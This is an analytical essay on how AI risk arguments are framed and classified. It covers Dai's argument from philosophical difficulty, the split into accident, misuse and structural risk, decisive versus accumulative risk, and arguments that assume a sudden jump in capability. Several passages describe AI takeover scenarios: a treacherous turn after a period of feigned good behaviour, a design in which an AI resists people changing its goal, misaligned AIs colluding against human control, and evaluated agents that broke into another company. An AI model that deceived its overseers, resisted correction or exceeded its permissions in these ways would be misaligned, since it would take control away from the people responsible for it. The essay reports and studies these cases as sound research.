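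Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange, and this ability has worked in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning check each other, but argued that both can be wrong in the same direction. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which people had exploited this weakness in others. These cases show that the check can fail, but they do not show how often it would fail against a persuasive machine. A comment on *Ironing out the squiggles*, a post about inputs that fool machines, cites research suggesting that human perception is not fully robust to them either, though perception may be a poor guide to values.

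Dai had no formal standard for judging whether a person's values are wrong. He said that values instilled by a cosmic ray hitting the brain seem more arbitrary than values learned in childhood or supported by deep philosophical reasons, and that random reactions to alien situations resemble the values instilled by the cosmic ray. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that solving the alignment problem requires dealing with a related possibility, that natural selection shaped some ordinary values in a way that gives people no reason to think they are correct.

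The third claim is that philosophy is too slow. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, posted on the same day in February 2019 as the main argument, Dai noted that humanity has worked on some philosophical problems for hundreds or thousands of years without a final solution. He compared philosophy to a computer that can revise its output any number of times. It may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer can't tell whether the current answer is final. Philosophers can always produce another counterargument, and they can't end a dispute with a proof as mathematicians can. The comparison may overrate philosophy, since nobody knows that philosophers would settle on the truth even with unlimited time.

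### Five ways for AI to go well

Dai originally saw three ways for AI to go right in this respect. He later added two suggested by other people (the last two below) and said they made him slightly more optimistic.

- People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI. Besides making much faster progress than philosophers have so far, they would have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe.
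- People solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program the AI to do philosophy itself. In 2013 Dai thought this might be the most promising approach, because few people had tried it and there was no strong evidence that it was impossibly hard. There was no visible progress either.
- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans to do the philosophy. Developers would have trouble testing a process they did not understand. Some designs also require the AI to become superhumanly powerful before it can solve its philosophical problems, so it might cause a disaster first.
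- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI but before space colonization. People then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AI, in what Dai and others call a "long reflection". The agreement has to hold the whole time, although anyone who broke it could gain an advantage over everyone else.
- AIs are corrigible, meaning that they let their users correct and control them. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs protect them and secure their share of the universe until they have the answers. There have to be enough such users, and ignorance must not lead to disaster in the meantime.

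*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* explains why it would be hard for an AI to copy how philosophers reason. Dai divided their reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating ideas, and updating a hidden state of mind that affects how they do both. Machine learning might capture how they evaluate ideas, and a computer could then search for the arguments that score best. But there is little data on how philosophers come up with ideas, and the hidden state cannot be observed at all. Dai did not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out these two parts would be safe in the long run.

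The proposal that relies on corrigible AI has a different weakness, because it depends on users keeping their good values while surrounded by powerful AIs. An AI could unintentionally corrupt those values. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or invent entertainment more addictive than social media. It might also answer a sincere request for moral advice with an extremely persuasive but wrong argument. A cautious AI could ask its user before doing anything doubtful, but the question itself might corrupt the user's values.

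Other people's AIs might deliberately corrupt users' values. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage, because an AI can easily measure whether its target has adopted the desired values, while a defending AI has to tell manipulation from useful information, which nobody knows how to measure. An AI can protect someone with simple, settled values by blocking every message that might change their mind, but the same filter would stop someone who is unsure what is right from learning.

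Dai proposed a hybrid design to deal with corruption. The AI's final goal would refer to what idealized humans would conclude after reflection, for example people whose brains a computer emulates in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. Running such an emulation would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from actual people. If those people became corrupted, it could later work out its aims from the idealized humans instead. The drawback is that the AI has to resist attempts by real people to change its final goal, so if the designers described the idealized humans badly, nobody could correct the mistake afterward.

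Shmi, a commenter on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, called the list an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had listed only the approaches he and others had thought of, and that their difficulty was useful evidence about the problem. Shmi accepted this but argued that people might make adequate progress on alignment without resolving every philosophical difficulty, just as quantum electrodynamics became the most precise theory in physics while remaining mathematically inconsistent. Physicists, however, could check their predictions by experiment, which philosophers generally cannot do.

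### When perfect obedience is not enough

In an invented example of how these problems could combine, a well-meaning council controls a thousand star systems and has an AI that carries out its intentions exactly. The council wants to know whether simulated people would be conscious, so it asks the AI for the best arguments on each side. It finds the case for consciousness overwhelming and orders the AI to fill the star systems with simulated people leading happy lives. The AI does so, but the argument was mistaken and the simulated people feel nothing, so the star systems contain no happiness.

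The council was not malicious or careless in the everyday sense, and the AI did not lie or disobey. A more obedient AI would have produced the same result. The council might never discover its mistake, because the simulated people would talk about their happiness just as real people do.

Competition could explain why the council didn't wait. Suppose it had an 80% chance of being right, and another thousand years of thought would have raised this to 99% while using 0.01% of its resources. If a wrong answer makes the project worthless, acting at once secures 80% of the possible value on average, and waiting secures about 99%. A council without rivals should wait. But if a rival would seize half the star systems during the delay and use them for something worthless, waiting secures only about 49%, and even a patient council has reason to risk acting at once. Dai's argument therefore relies heavily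 on competition and coordination.

### Whether the problem can wait

Another commenter, William_S, distinguished an optimal future from a pretty good one, in which humanity's descendants live happy lives but miss out on much larger possibilities. He accepted Dai's argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not as proof that a pretty good future was out of reach without that effort. Dai thought there was a significant chance that people would get lucky, but he did not want to rely on luck. Whether a pretty good future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much better the best one would be, which is an unsolved philosophical question.

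People could leave the work until later, even if the answers matter a great deal. Dai's long reflection is a plan to do that, and he guessed that people would need at least a hundred years. Keeping options open that long would be difficult. People whose values have already changed may see no reason to change them back, and Dai warned that an AI that adopted his hybrid design late probably would not undo earlier corruption.

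Shah hoped that a person and a corrigible AI could make faster progress by working on metaphilosophy together, with the AI holding back potentially harmful questions until they understood what corrupts people. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI may not help much with it but would still speed up technology in the meantime.

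Technology already advances faster than philosophy, so Shah asked whether AI would make the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. He thought it might do the opposite, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, and there is plenty of philosophical writing to train on. Dai replied that science has even more writing and can also test ideas against experiments, so developers can push machine learning much harder there before it goes wrong. He added that companies would earn more from technical ability than from philosophical ability, and that if an AI seemed to help with philosophy, it would be hard to know whether it was leading people astray. Shah remained optimistic but admitted that he had no good arguments for his view, and he left the claim out of his newsletter.

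That question is still the main difficulty for people who expect AI to do the philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives reasons to think that AI could be good at it, but grants that the answers generally can't be verified and that this is the biggest part of the challenge. The essay was a guest post for Forethought, which studies how people might thrive under extremely fast AI progress. In the 2026 Forethought interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Fin Moorhouse and Dai discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed whether well-designed institutions could secure a good future without philosophical agreement. Another Forethought interview discussed the worry that people will reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them, and so lock in something mediocre.

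Some philosophical questions may have no right answers. People would then have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse, and an AI could not discover this for them. That would make it more important to do some of this work before handing decisions to machines.

The argument gives much stronger reasons to think the problem is dangerous and neglected than to think it is tractable. Shah was unsure how important the problem was but agreed that almost no one was working on it. In 2013 Dai wanted to make people smarter before anyone built an AI of this kind, because he thought its philosophical problems were probably too hard for people at their current level of intelligence. Others who think the problems are too hard to solve in time conclude that AI development should slow down. One critic replied that metaphilosophy needs a much narrower scope, because people could otherwise use a problem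 with no solution to justify policies as burdensome as a pause.

### Whether it is a problem about AI

Ngo later added a note to his list saying that he no longer really thought of the human safety problem as an AI safety problem. Shah had told Dai something similar in 2019. He thought the main problem was that people handle unfamiliar moral questions badly and that progress keeps creating them, with or without AI. Dai largely agreed. He thought moral and philosophical progress would be more likely to keep up with technology in a world without AI, but he would still have been quite worried about human safety there.

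Although the problem can exist without AI, Dai wrote that AI designers have an opportunity to reduce it and an obligation not to make it worse. He gave the example of a world without nuclear weapons, where someone creates an AI that is extremely good at developing them and only slightly better than humans at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody develop such weapons. But if more than one country has the AI, and each copy faithfully serves its user, the weapons will probably arrive before other kinds of progress that might have made them less dangerous. An AI that is much better at technology than at philosophy could do similar harm more gradually.

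This problem falls outside alignment because each AI does what its overseers intend, but it still belongs to AI safety if better design would reduce the harm. Shah thought deliberate manipulation was mainly a problem of incentives, which needed work on strategy and policy. Dai also wanted technical work, including work on AI that can tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one.

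## Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division into accidents, misuse and structure, February 2019

In Dai's example of an AI that excels at designing nuclear weapons, nothing malfunctions and nobody has malicious aims, but everyone ends up in more danger. In the same month, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the usual way of dividing up AI risk omitted harm of this kind. Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They wrote for Lawfare, which is read by people who work on law and national security.

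Ngo had listed arguments for working on AI safety, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe sorted causes of harm. Their division is mainly useful to someone who already worries about AI and wants to know what to do.

### Three perspectives on one harm

Researchers had been separating accidents from other problems for some time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine-learning systems, for example when designers specify the wrong objective. By 2019 it was common to divide AI risk in two:

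- Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. People who work on it try to make systems robust in new conditions and easier for humans to understand.
- Misuse risk is harm from people using AI unethically, above all with malicious aims. Examples include fake videos that disrupt politics and drones that find their own targets. The usual responses limit who can get hold of dangerous capabilities, for instance by reviewing research before publication.

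Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that people who think in terms of accidents and misuse look only at the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong, and then propose remedies for that step. These remedies include ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain is often much longer, and there may be better places to intervene.

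They therefore added a structural perspective. Structural risk is harm that arises because AI changes the incentives and environment in which people act, or because existing incentives shape how AI is built.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies planned to travel on interlocking timetables, so a government that mobilized had to do it quickly and completely. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive and uncertain governments into a general war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't prove that it caused the war.

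Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the perspectives by asking how the risk would have changed if one agent had behaved differently, for example if a malicious person had lost the motive or the means to do harm, or an engineer had been more patient, competent or cautious. If the harm would have been much less likely, the accident and misuse perspectives are adequate. If the risk would have stayed about the same, it makes more sense to change the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

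For example, suppose fifty hikers cross a steep slope, and each has an independent 2% chance of starting an avalanche. The chance of at least one avalanche is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Persuading one hiker to stay at home lowers it to 63%. Sending all fifty by a gentler route, where each has a 0.5% chance, lowers it to 22%.

The test is more useful for deciding where to intervene than for classifying harms, which it does imperfectly. Stopping one terrorist out of many also leaves the total risk almost unchanged, yet terrorism is a standard example of misuse. And some individuals, such as a president who can sign a treaty, can change the structure by themselves.

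### AI's effect on structure: nuclear deterrence

The structural perspective covers influence in both directions. AI can change the situations in which people make decisions, and those situations can change how people build and use AI. The clearest example of the first in 2019 was nuclear deterrence:

1. Two rival states each have enough well-protected weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. This is called a secure second-strike capability.
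2. Neither state can gain much by attacking first, because the other would hit back.
3. AI, combined with better sensors, makes it easier to collect and process data on the location of missiles, submarines and command systems.
4. One state begins to fear that its rival could destroy these weapons before it has a chance to use them.
5. In a crisis, that state is under pressure to escalate first, even if it only wants to defend itself.

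Suppose a state counts a loss of 100 if its rival strikes first and no loss if neither side strikes. Let *L* be its loss if it strikes first itself, and *p* the probability it gives to a strike by the rival. Attacking looks better than waiting when

*p* × 100 > *L*.

If the rival can retaliate with most of its weapons, *L* might be 90, and the state would have to be more than 90% sure that an attack was coming. If AI allows a first strike to destroy most of those weapons, *L* might fall to 30, and a suspicion of just over 30% would be enough. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to suspect the other. (These figures are also invented.)

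Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, points out that a suspected ability to destroy the other side's arsenal could upset the balance even if the technology didn't work. He adds that advances in remote sensing have been causing this concern for more than a decade, so AI would accelerate an existing problem.

A calmer leader might get a state through one crisis, but the state's weapons would be just as exposed in the next. If war followed, it might not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said the plausibility of this scenario remained to be seen.

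They gave several other examples. If AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins. AI could also favor very large companies, make replacing workers with machines more attractive, and make personal data easier to collect and sell. These could all be serious harms, but a monopoly or a loss of privacy is not an existential catastrophe. The examples about war are much more relevant to someone concerned mainly with the very long term.

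### Structure's effect on AI: the Uber crash

In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. According to the investigations that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched that system off. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system.

The engineers were afraid that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because its market prospects were poor. The causal chain therefore runs from the market to the executive to the engineers to the brake. Someone who looked only at the last step would have tried to improve the vision system, even though it had worked.

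If an engineer had insisted on leaving the brake on, this victim would probably have lived. But the general rate of such crashes might not fall much, because other engineers under similar pressure, at Uber or elsewhere, might still make the same choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more or better engineers might have helped, but they argue that technical improvements are not enough while the pressure remains.

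One crash cannot show how common this is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support from a simplified game in which pairs of people raced each other and falling behind drove players to make unsafe choices. A game cannot show how strongly the same pressure acts on companies, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that competition does not always reduce safety. Legal liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable products can all encourage safety.

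Military competition is harder to manage because no authority above countries can impose the same rules on all competitors, as legislatures, agencies and courts can within a country. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents, but he thought the United States might adopt them anyway if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

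### What policymakers would do differently

The first two columns of this table summarize the general account, and the other two apply it to the two main examples.

| Perspective | What policy tries to change | Uber crash | Nuclear deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | The competence and caution of engineers, and the reliability of systems | Better vision and braking systems | Little to fix, since the systems work as intended |
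| Misuse | The motives of malicious people and their access to AI | Little to fix, since nobody wanted a crash | Little to fix, since both states may be acting defensively |
| Structure | The incentives that everyone faces | Regulation and liability that apply to all companies | Agreements that reduce both sides' fear of a first strike |

Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended bringing more social scientists and historians into AI policy, since many of them study how outcomes such as war and segregation can come about without anyone wanting them. They also recommended spending more time on shared norms and institutions. For these to work, the parties have to agree on what the problem is and which behavior is unacceptable. They also need the technology to detect violations and enough political power to punish them.

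This makes structural risk harder to reduce than it might first appear. A company can repair its own braking system alone, but it can't remove the pressure on its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found some hope in structural risks being shared, since even rivals can gain by reducing them. They cited the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, from which the United States withdrew in 2002. They conceded that such agreements may work only for a while.

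### Whether structure is a category at all

Other people soon began using "structural risk" to mean somewhat different things. Sam Clarke, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jess Whittlestone tried to clarify the term in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). They saw structure primarily as a perspective that people can take on any risk. The Uber crash can therefore be both an accident and a risk with structural causes.

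If so, there is no point in asking what percentage of existential risk from AI is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone suggested asking how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much that risk would fall if people changed the incentives. These questions have useful answers even if the causes overlap.

They found it helpful to distinguish two groups of risks, one for each direction of influence. "AI risks with structural causes" include the Uber crash and the spread of language models that people can misuse, which researchers publish partly to build their reputations. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include nuclear war after the loss of second-strike capabilities, and dangerous biotechnology that arrives sooner because AI speeds up research. Only some of these risks involve malicious people.

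The meaning of "accident" was already shifting. In some stories of gradual AI takeover, competent people with no bad intentions hand over control because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily. Clarke and Whittlestone said that these risks need not be accidents, because they can happen without incompetence. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe had defined accidents by whether the *system* behaves as intended, so a takeover by misaligned AI would count as an accident even if everyone involved were competent.

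Clarke later commented on the post that the terms mostly introduced unnecessary and confusing abstraction. He reasoned that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of these. One could name a risk after whichever cause contributes most, but he thought it was unclear what "most" would mean.

Another comment proposed a scale from law:

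- intent, where the person wants the harm;
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect;
- recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of harm;
- negligence, where the person should have known;
- accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know.

This scale handles the Uber case better than a choice between accident and misuse. If the engineers realized that switching off the brake might cause a crash, they were reckless. However, it measures blame, and two equally reckless engineers might need very different remedies if one was under commercial pressure and the other was just impatient.

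### Krueger's attack and Shah's reply

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that people should stop dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse. He objected that "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted, which excuses developers who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a supervillain who wants to destroy the world, when almost nobody wants that. He expected reckless and negligent deployment instead, because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a small risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit.

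Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality. A developer might believe that releasing a system has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone. If they consider only their own life, they may accept that risk for a large enough fortune. But with eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight million lives. The developer does not intend this harm, but could foresee it.

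Shah disagreed about the connotations. He said that when a company releases a product, calling a disaster an accident tends to invite blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" instead suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. He agreed that "accident" can imply a lack of blame in situations that don't involve releasing a technology or product.

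Krueger admitted that this was a good point and that there was a rhetorical case against calling risks structural. He still thought the usual framing led people to believe developers only needed to be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

Others defended the distinction because newcomers need it. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, reported that people often assume a warning about AI killing everyone is about somebody who *wants* that to happen, even after he has repeatedly told them it isn't. For mixed cases, Rob Bensinger proposed a rule that if a would-be dictator builds an AGI and cannot control it, the result counts as an accident, because the dictator's aims no longer affect the outcome.

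Byrnes nevertheless agreed that the two categories were not exhaustive. If two countries used AGIs to fight a war and humanity died in the crossfire, the AGIs might have done what their operators asked, and neither country would necessarily have been a bad actor. The example supports Krueger's main objection, that accident and misuse are not the only options.

Much of the dispute was about the word "accident", and Shah's examples show that calling something an accident does not always excuse anyone. The more important disagreement is about how far careful developers could reduce the danger by themselves. If less careful competitors would overtake them, incentives are a large part of the problem, whatever people call it. Krueger also claimed that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and recommended a post by Clarke and Whittlestone as a good primer. But Clarke and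 Whittlestone explain in that post why it makes little sense to call a proportion of the risk structural if structure is only a perspective.

### Categories in use today

The three-part division spread despite these objections. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) adopted it in a discussion of European law and cited the 2019 article for structural risk.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, used four categories, each with its own remedies:

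| Category | Kind of cause | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Audits, several layers of defense, better information security |
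| Rogue AIs | Internal to the AI | Technical research on keeping AI under control |

This division splits accident risk in two. A laboratory that leaks a dangerous model has had an accident in the ordinary sense, like those at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. An AI that deceives its developers to gain power is a different problem that a better safety culture alone would not solve.

The closest thing to an official list of AI risks is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions range from fabricated information to loss of control over AI. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, and the two it discusses are effects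 on the labor market and on human autonomy. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

These headings cover AI's effect on structure but don't include a separate category for structure's effect on AI. Bengio and colleagues discuss the pressure to put speed ahead of safety, but as an obstacle to managing risks. That is reasonable, because competition usually does harm by making something else go wrong.

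In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not intend this, so it was an accident, or what the international report calls a malfunction. If a person had deliberately used AI to do the same thing, it would have been misuse. Calling the break-in structural as well would require evidence that commercial or other pressure affected how OpenAI ran or isolated the test.

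Researchers still disagree about how to classify competition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists "competitive dynamics" as a separate risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes races between developers as an amplifier of other risks, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that competition often works through other mechanisms instead of starting a disaster itself. Adding up estimates for competition and malfunctions can therefore count the same disaster twice, such as one caused by an unsafe system that a company rushed out to beat its competitors.

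Kilian tried to make structural risk more precise, in a framework that he last revised in May 2025. He built on Clarke's two groups and added a third:

- Antecedent structural causes exist before the AI does its damage. A race that leads a company to release an untested model is one example.
- Antecedent AI system causes begin with the technology, as when algorithms that select content on social media change what people believe.
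- Deleterious feedback loops occur when each effect strengthens its own cause. Companies speed up development to stay ahead, governments invest more because they fear falling behind, and the investment intensifies competition between companies.

Kilian traced all three to trust, power and incentives, which act on individuals, organizations, states and the whole world. The feedback loops are the most useful addition, because they explain how a small initial pressure could grow. But he also counted the use of AI to design a biological weapon as an AI system cause, although it is a clear case of misuse, which makes it hard to say what structural risk excludes. He conceded that finding the first cause was a chicken-and-egg problem, and that treating structure as a perspective may be clearer.

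### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead divides the risks by how a catastrophe develops. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, as in the classic case. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

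She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices have many security flaws. None of this is an existential catastrophe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response. Countries preoccupied with their own crises fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

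A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligence, while an accumulative one starts with many ordinary AI systems. The superintelligence can reach nearly every important part of society, whereas the ordinary systems damage particular parts and the damage spreads to connected ones. The decisive catastrophe accelerates in one direction from the start. In the accumulative case, society can recover from some of the early shocks, but each shock leaves it less able to cope with the next.

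Each of these hypotheses can involve more than one of the categories of accidents, misuse and structure. The attack on the power grids is misuse, the failures of AI systems that make it worse are accidents, and the economic and political weakness is structural. A decisive catastrophe could also have structural causes if competition led a company to release a superintelligence before it was safe.

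Kasirzadeh wants governments to prepare for both decisive and accumulative risk. She recommends addressing decisive risk with centralized controls like those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI development. Accumulative risk requires many bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for signs of a wider crisis. She also thinks researchers who study present-day harms such as surveillance and misinformation have more in common with those who study existential risk than either group usually assumes.

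One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is good evidence that shocks can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since societies kept functioning through the pandemic. A second objection is that nobody could predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She answers that monitoring and computer simulations could help identify warning signs, though she grants that much of this work remains to be done.

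The accumulative hypothesis does not require a superintelligence or a sudden jump in capability, so many objections to the classic case do not apply to it. It does require that society suffer damage faster than people can repair it, and that the final collapse be irreversible. The scenario shows how this might happen but gives little indication of how likely it is.

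## Tom Adamczewski's sorting of arguments by their assumptions, May 2019

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) asked which of the arguments then in circulation depended on a sudden jump in capability, five years before Kasirzadeh described a route to catastrophe without one. He wrote it in February 2019 at the Governance of AI Programme of the Future of Humanity Institute, and credited many of its ideas to Garfinkel. In May he posted it on his blog unrevised, "despite significant flaws", because he was starting a new job.

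Adamczewski picked out the main features of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and asked which of them later authors had kept. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* names three: "a focus on the alignment problem", "the discontinuity assumption" and "the resulting conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely". The first two are premises from which Bostrom draws the third, so an author who gives up either premise has to replace it or settle for a weaker conclusion.

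### What depends on a jump

According to Adamczewski, Bostrom's argument relies on a discontinuity at three points:

- A single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. For this it has to be far more powerful than every other AI, but if progress is gradual, its rivals will probably be nearly as capable.
- People cannot solve the alignment problem by trial and error. With gradual progress they could watch weaker systems fail and improve the next ones.
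- The AI makes a "treacherous turn", which means that it behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win. Shah, summarizing the document in a comment, added that without a jump people would presumably see less capable systems try to deceive them and fail.

A reader who rejects the jump has grounds to doubt all three of these reasons to fear a misaligned AI, even though they look separate.

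Confidence in the jump was already falling. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel said that many people, including himself, had become more skeptical of the classic arguments over two or three years. He said a 2018 post by Christiano against a fast takeoff seemed to have been very influential, and he saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a post that discusses the supposed shift in arguments, compares three older technologies to work out what would have to be true for AI to advance in a sudden jump. Guns started out worse than crossbows and improved through many small inventions. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because very few people were working on it and partly because there are few useful stages between not flying and flying. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly because a chain reaction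 does not happen until all the necessary pieces are in place. AI is too commercially valuable to be neglected as flight was, so someone who expects a jump has to believe in a threshold like the one for a chain reaction.

Self-improvement alone does not create such a threshold. An AI somewhat below human level can already speed up AI research a little, and a better one can speed it up more, so progress could accelerate smoothly. An argument that self-improvement would cause a jump also has to assume that systems just below some level run out of improvements while systems just above it keep finding more.

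### The three groups

Adamczewski's sorting produces three groups of arguments.

| Group | Needs misalignment? | Needs a discontinuity? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with a jump (Bostrom) | Yes | Yes | Existential catastrophe is likely |
| Misalignment without a jump (Christiano, Grace) | Yes | No | Human values gradually lose control of the future |
| Misuse, great-power war, erosion of values by competition | No | No | Serious harm, but rarely an existential catastrophe |

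Christiano and Grace argued that unless people solve the alignment problem before advanced AI is widely used across the economy, human values will eventually fade from prominence. Shah explained that the decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's version depends on the gap between the most capable agent and the next most capable one, whereas gradual loss of control depends on the gap between AIs and humans. If humans score 1 on a capability scale and the two best AIs score 100 and 98, neither AI can easily dominate the other, but humans are far behind both.

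The remaining arguments would still apply if every AI did what its overseers intended. Besides misuse and war between great powers, Adamczewski included the worry that competition will erode what people value. For instance, a society that spends heavily on art and leisure might fall behind one that puts everything into growth, until nobody can care about anything else and still compete. According to Shah's summary, nobody had worked these arguments out in detail, and it was unclear why they were about AI in particular and not about any important technology. If the danger is great-power war in general, the best response may be to work on diplomacy. Shah himself said he had no idea how likely these risks were.

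If the alignment problem were solved, Bostrom's and Christiano's arguments would both fail, but the arguments from misuse and war would still hold. Proof that AI will improve gradually would defeat only Bostrom's. Someone persuaded by Bostrom and Christiano therefore has a less secure case for prioritizing AI safety than someone persuaded by Christiano and the argument from war, because a single discovery about alignment could defeat both Bostrom's and Christiano's arguments.

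The grouping leaves out one combination, a sudden jump in AI capabilities without misalignment. If one company's obedient AI moved far ahead of all others this way, whoever controlled it might gain the decisive advantage that Bostrom feared a machine would gain. This kind of misuse would be much more dangerous than misuse in a world where many people have similar systems.

A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* also thought that whether an argument was "early" or "recent" did not fully match whether it assumed a jump. One early concern was that an AI that rewrites itself might not keep its values, which could happen at any speed. Arms races are a more recent concern, but they make most sense if the competitors *expect* a jump that will reward whoever gets there first. Even a false expectation could cause a race, so part of the case about conflict depends on what governments and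 companies believe about discontinuity.

### Why people might not correct a gradual problem

In Bostrom's argument, a sudden jump in capability explains why nobody fixes the AI in time. Without a jump, Christiano and Grace need another explanation, and Adamczewski was not satisfied that anyone had given one. According to a passage that a commenter quotes, apparently from the document, AI without a jump would stay at each level of capability long enough for people to gain experience with it, see small accidents and fix their causes. A moderate jump might lead to accidents that kill thousands of people, but it would seem to take a very strong one for AI to cause an existential catastrophe at a single moment.

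The commenter agreed that slower progress makes the problem easier but doubted that a slight slowdown would be enough. They were confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but less sure about anything faster. In their scenario, AGI accidents get worse for years or even decades. Nobody can get alignment right, or the aligned designs are much less powerful and people can't resist tinkering with the unsafe ones. Each accident causes bitter political disagreement. Some countries ban the research, while others speed it up on the theory that smarter systems will help with alignment. Eventually one of the accidents is an existential catastrophe.

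Shah gave a simpler answer, which was that even if everyone can see that an early system is misaligned, it may not be easy to fix, and people may keep using it because it is "aligned enough" to be useful at that level of capability. This is a good reply to the idea that noticing a problem nearly solves it. A company with a profitable system that occasionally misbehaves has an obvious reason to patch the worst behavior and keep running it.

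Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten generations of AI separate the first visible misalignment from systems too powerful to correct, and that each generation gives people an independent 30% chance of solving the problem. The chance that they fail every time is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, compared with 70% if a jump leaves them only one attempt. If there is also a one in five chance that the problem is too hard for anyone to solve in that period, the chance of failure rises to about 22%, and further generations can never bring it below 20%. Adamczewski's doubt is therefore strongest if people learn something from each accident, while the commenter's scenario is most plausible if the accidents all come from one difficulty that nobody knows how to overcome.

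People also have to recognize the warnings. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a dialogue in Asterisk between the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, Narayanan assumes that a clear warning would come before it was too late. If none came, he says, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't measured the right things. Cotra is less sure that people could rely on some AIs to keep others in check, since misaligned systems that are collectively very powerful might cooperate to undermine human control.

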